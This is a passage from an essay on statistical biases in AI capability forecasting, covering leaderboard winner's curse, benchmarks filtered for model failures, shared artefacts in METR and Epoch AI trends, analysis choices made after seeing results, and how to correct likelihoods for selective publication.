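3. averaged this excess over 5,000 draws and multiplied it by √(268/500), because scores on 500 tasks are less noisy.

The estimated inflation was 0.9 percentage points. The top score had risen 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than that, so it is doubtful that each new leader was really better than the one before. The measured pace over the whole year is less affected, because the old and new records were both inflated and much of the inflation cancels when we subtract one from the other.

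To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked entries on half of a benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the winner's average error was 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after. The largest corrections, over 3 points, were on two benchmarks with 50 tasks each. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

When many programs take the same test, the best score can be high by luck alone. If 1,000 programs answer 100 yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin, the best will typically get about 66 right. *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (2023) uses a similar example to distinguish the best observed score from the performance of the best program.

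Developers can also select the best result before anyone else sees a score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. The best of 27 equally good variants would score about two standard deviations too high. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a consistent upward bias in experiments that tuned a setup and then reported the best version's score.

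One remedy is to choose AI models by a rule that ignores their scores, such as every main numbered release from three companies. Epoch AI included such a set among its four ways of preparing the data, and its broad conclusions held in all four. So counting only record-breaking models probably isn't enough to explain the speed-up of 2024. The effect also seems too small. From October 2024 to November 2025, METR's record rose by 3.3 doublings, whereas the earlier pace would have produced 2.0. Going from two contenders to ten would explain at most 0.5 of the extra 1.3 doublings.

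A forecaster who prefers the frontier series can correct it as Xu and colleagues did or use the zoom correction from Zrnic and Fithian (2024), *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*. The zoom correction gives valid confidence intervals for a selected winner, even when the candidates' errors are related.

### Benchmarks chosen because AI models fail them

A benchmark is most useful when AI models still fail much of it. According to METR (2026), its researchers mostly write tasks that AI models can't do yet but may manage in one or two years, and this could introduce selection bias.

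If a benchmark keeps only tasks that the best current AI model failed, a chart that starts from that model's score of zero can show a jump without any progress. Suppose a designer has 90 candidate tasks. The model always solves 30, never solves another 30 and solves each of the remaining 30 half the time. The designer runs the model once on each task and keeps the 45 or so it fails, about 15 of which it sometimes solves. The model scores zero on the new benchmark because of how the tasks were chosen, but on a second try it would solve about 17%. Another AI model of equal ability could solve up to half, because the designer didn't pick the tasks for its weaknesses.

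To avoid this, the designer can choose tasks without looking at AI results, for example by sampling from a list of real jobs. If that is impractical, the forecaster should estimate the trend without the AI model that was used to filter the tasks.

Dropping old benchmarks from an index can also exaggerate progress. Evaluators have good reason to drop a benchmark once AI models score near 100%, but they may also lose interest in one where scores stay near zero for years. The index would then consist mostly of tests on which AI is improving. Evaluators can limit this by keeping benchmarks where scores barely rise and publishing their rule for removing benchmarks.

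Developers also train AI models to do well on what evaluators measure. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that limited extra data from Chatbot Arena could raise performance on a related test by up to 112%. The problem is hard to avoid because companies can train AI models by trial and error on any task that software can grade. Naam argues that automatic grading also favours clear-cut tasks over messy real work. Infobae reports that METR similarly warned that Anthropic's index could exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to verify.

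These effects probably make AI models look more capable than they are in ordinary work, but they don't necessarily change the trend. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, even though time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. A forecaster can check for training aimed at benchmarks by following one that developers have little reason to train for.

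### Could one artefact bend both charts?

The ECI and METR's time horizons both show a speed-up in 2024. A forum essay argues that the speed-up may appear in both because researchers began giving reasoning tests to reasoning models.

For example, suppose AI models gain one point a year in general knowledge and three in reasoning, and neither pace changes. If reasoning makes up 20% of an index's tests, the index rises by 1.4 points a year. If new tests raise that share to 60%, the index rises by 2.2 points a year, an apparent speed-up of 57%.

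Many new benchmarks for mathematics, programming and reasoning appeared in 2024. According to the essay, scores on benchmarks released since then climb about 1.5 times as steeply with capability as scores on older ones. METR's suite also combines 66 very short tasks, single steps that take people seconds, with longer tasks that are mostly small projects. The share of tasks solved starts to rise faster once AI models have solved about a quarter of them, roughly where the short tasks end. A project needs several correct steps, so steady improvement on individual steps could produce this acceleration.

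Agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence of a speed-up if both could go wrong for the same reason, even though they use different data and methods. Suppose each measure shows a bend 80% of the time if progress sped up and 20% of the time if it didn't. If their errors are independent, two bends are 16 times as likely with a speed-up as without one. If the measures always bend together, two bends are only 4 times as likely, the same as for one measure alone.

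The evidence that a shared artefact explains the speed-up is mixed. Epoch AI's WeirdML index shows no speed-up. It uses a single benchmark with a fixed mix of tests, but has little data from before reasoning models.

The argument is weaker for METR's chart. METR gave the same 228 tasks to all the AI models it retested, so the mix of tasks didn't change. A steeper fall in success also doesn't by itself move the point where success crosses 50%. Moving it would take a change in how quickly tasks get harder for AI as they get longer. Nguyen and Fithian did find such a change, but correcting for it would make the later speed-up look larger.

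The ECI's statistical model estimates how steep each benchmark is, so only errors in those estimates distort the trend. According to the essay, the steepness gap between old and new benchmarks grows from 1.5 to about 2 when a penalty that pulls the estimates together is removed from the model. If 2 is correct, the index could overstate recent growth by up to a third, and Epoch AI's speed-up of 1.9 times would fall to about 1.4. This rough calculation leaves out the changing mix of skills.

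A shared artefact could therefore explain part of the ECI's bend, but it probably doesn't fully explain both bends. A good test would be to run AI models from before and after 2024 on one fixed set of tasks, all of similar length and kind, that both groups sometimes fail.

### Choices made after seeing the result

A forecaster can choose the start date, the scale, the curve and the success rate after seeing which ones give a striking result. The statistician Andrew Gelman calls this the garden of forking paths. In *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, he argues that a p-value depends partly on what the researcher would have done if the data had been different. Even a single honest analysis can therefore mislead, and reporting every analysis the researcher ran isn't enough to fix the problem.

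For example, suppose a forecaster looks at a new AI model's 50% and 80% time horizons and tests only the more surprising one. If the two measures were independent and each test used the 5% significance level, the chance of a false alarm would be almost 10%. METR estimates both from one curve, so they aren't independent, but they can still move in opposite directions. In its March audit, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternative curves lowered recent 50% time horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% time horizons by up to 100%.

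Reporting results for every reasonable combination of choices shows how much the answer depends on them. The table gives a small example, using METR's published values to test whether progress sped up in 2025. Each value is the pace after a chosen AI model divided by the pace from GPT-4 up to that model, so a value above 1 means a speed-up. The chosen model is either Claude 3.7 Sonnet or o3, which came out seven weeks apart, and the later period ends with either GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5.

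| Dividing point | End point | With 170 tasks | With 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| o3 | GPT-5 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| o3 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

Someone could use these numbers to claim that the pace of progress had almost doubled or that it had slowed slightly. The dividing point matters most, because if its measured value is too low, the earlier pace looks too slow and the later pace too fast.

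To build a useful grid, a forecaster should:

1. List the choices, and the reasonable options for each, before looking at the new result.
2. Run every combination that makes sense, leaving out only those with a stated fault.
3. Publish all the results and show which choice changes the answer most.
4. Run the same grid on simulated data without a speed-up, to see how often it would give an equally strong overall result.

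The last step matters because all the cells share the same measurements. Six of the eight values in the table are above 1 before rounding, but they provide much less evidence than six separate confirmations would. Someone can also bias a grid by filling it with weak analyses that favor the same conclusion, so each option needs a reason for being included.

*Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) applies this idea to a published comparison of prediction methods and examines how each choice affected the results. A more recent example is Epoch AI's test of eight curves, which calculated errors over five forecasting periods.

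### Can anyone "p-hack" a likelihood?

P-hacking means trying different data or analyses until the p-value falls below a threshold. Yudkowsky claims that nobody can do this to a likelihood without outright lying. He argues that a Bayesian can't expect an experiment to shift their belief in a known direction. If one possible result would raise their probability for a hypothesis, others must lower it enough to keep the average the same.

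The claim largely holds for optional stopping if the researcher reports all the data and fixes the rival hypothesis in advance. But a forum commenter objects that someone could flip a coin ten times and show only the heads. If there were four heads, the reported flips alone would favour a coin that lands heads 75% of the time over a fair one by 5 to 1. All ten flips, including the six hidden tails, would favour the fair coin by nearly 13 to 1.

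Another commenter replied that hiding the tails is a form of lying, because readers expect a scientific paper to disclose all relevant data. The critic answered that p-values would be equally safe by that standard. Results can also go missing without any deception, for example when journals reject studies that found nothing.

The critic is right that likelihoods don't protect against missing results. They also don't protect against a rival hypothesis chosen after seeing the results, and a reader who sees only the likelihood ratio may not know that such a hypothesis needs a low prior probability.

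Choosing among benchmarks causes the same problem. Suppose a forecaster tests a fixed rival to the old trend on 20 independent benchmarks and reports only the largest likelihood ratio. If the old trend still holds, that ratio can have up to a 64% chance of reaching 20. The average of all 20 ratios would have at most a 5% chance, even if the benchmarks were related, because its expected value is still 1.

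### Putting the selection into the likelihood

If we know how someone selected the results, we can include the selection in the likelihood. Suppose an evaluator publishes a score only if it passes some threshold, and readers don't know how many scores it withheld. Then

corrected ratio = ordinary ratio × P(published | old trend) / P(published | rival)

For example, suppose the rival explanation is a level shift of 0.5 doublings, and scores scatter with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings. If we ignore selective publication, a score 0.8 doublings above the old line has a likelihood ratio of 3.0 in favour of the shift. But if the evaluator publishes only scores more than 0.5 doublings above the line, a score has a 16% chance of being published under the old trend and a 50% chance under the shift. Correcting for this difference lowers the ratio to 0.95, so the score is hardly evidence either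 way.

Knowing how many scores are missing also helps. If the evaluator says it withheld three others, we multiply the ordinary ratio by 0.50/0.84 for each one. This factor is the probability that a score is withheld under the shift, divided by the same probability under the old trend. The result favours the old trend by 1.6 to 1.

A frontier series needs a different formula. If the score is the best of *n* equally able AI models with independent errors, its probability density is

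n · f(x) · F(x)^(n−1)

where f(x) is the density for a single AI model and F(x) is the probability that one model scores below x. If the score of 0.8 was the best of ten, it favours the old trend by 3.6 to 1, because the best of ten should have been even higher after a level shift.

These corrections are impossible without knowing the selection rule. In the coin example, a reader who sees only the four heads has to guess how many tails there were. If every total number of flips is equally plausible, the four heads favour the fair coin by 1.5 to 1, but that ratio depends on the guess. At best, a forecaster can calculate the ratio for several plausible rules and report the range.

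METR's study of Anthropic omits confidential details that Anthropic says it redacted because they could help other developers. METR saw the material before it was redacted, so the redactions didn't bias its own estimate. But readers can't tell whether the missing evidence would make the speed-up look stronger or weaker, or calculate how probable the remaining evidence would be for a given speed-up.

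### What to fix and publish

The most direct protection is preregistration, which means publishing the hypotheses and the analysis before the results exist. For a trend in AI capabilities, a forecaster should register:

- the measure, the version of the task suite and the rule for counting cheating
- which AI models will count, and the date of the test
- the old trend and the rival, each with a predicted value and a range
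- the likelihood ratio or p-value that would count as a change
- what happens if a score is missing or is only a lower bound.

A recent forecast shows the benefit of publishing predictions in advance. *Think Fast* used data up to April 2026 to forecast time horizons for AI models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. Its median prediction was that they could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and it estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* then put OpenAI's model at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour.

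Even the bottom of that range is above the 2028 prediction, and nobody could have adjusted the forecast to fit the result. However, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the tasks, which makes the estimate imprecise. A result from one AI model also can't show whether the slope changed.

Evaluators should also publish results for every AI model they test, including those that don't set a record. METR publishes a time horizon once a model is public and it has an estimate it is confident in, but warns that its chart isn't a complete record. Its page has listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a published time horizon. GPT-5.5 was far above the trend in the UK institute's cyber tests, while Opus 4.7 was close to the old trend on Anthropic's index, so the omissions don't all favour the same conclusion. If an evaluator has to leave a model out, it should explain why and say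 whether it had already seen the model's results when it decided.

Raw data let other people check choices that the evaluator didn't consider. METR shares its data and analysis code, so Nguyen and Fithian could test a different relation between task length and difficulty. An evaluator can publish a table of which AI models passed which tasks without revealing the tasks. Xu and colleagues' correction needs little more than that table.
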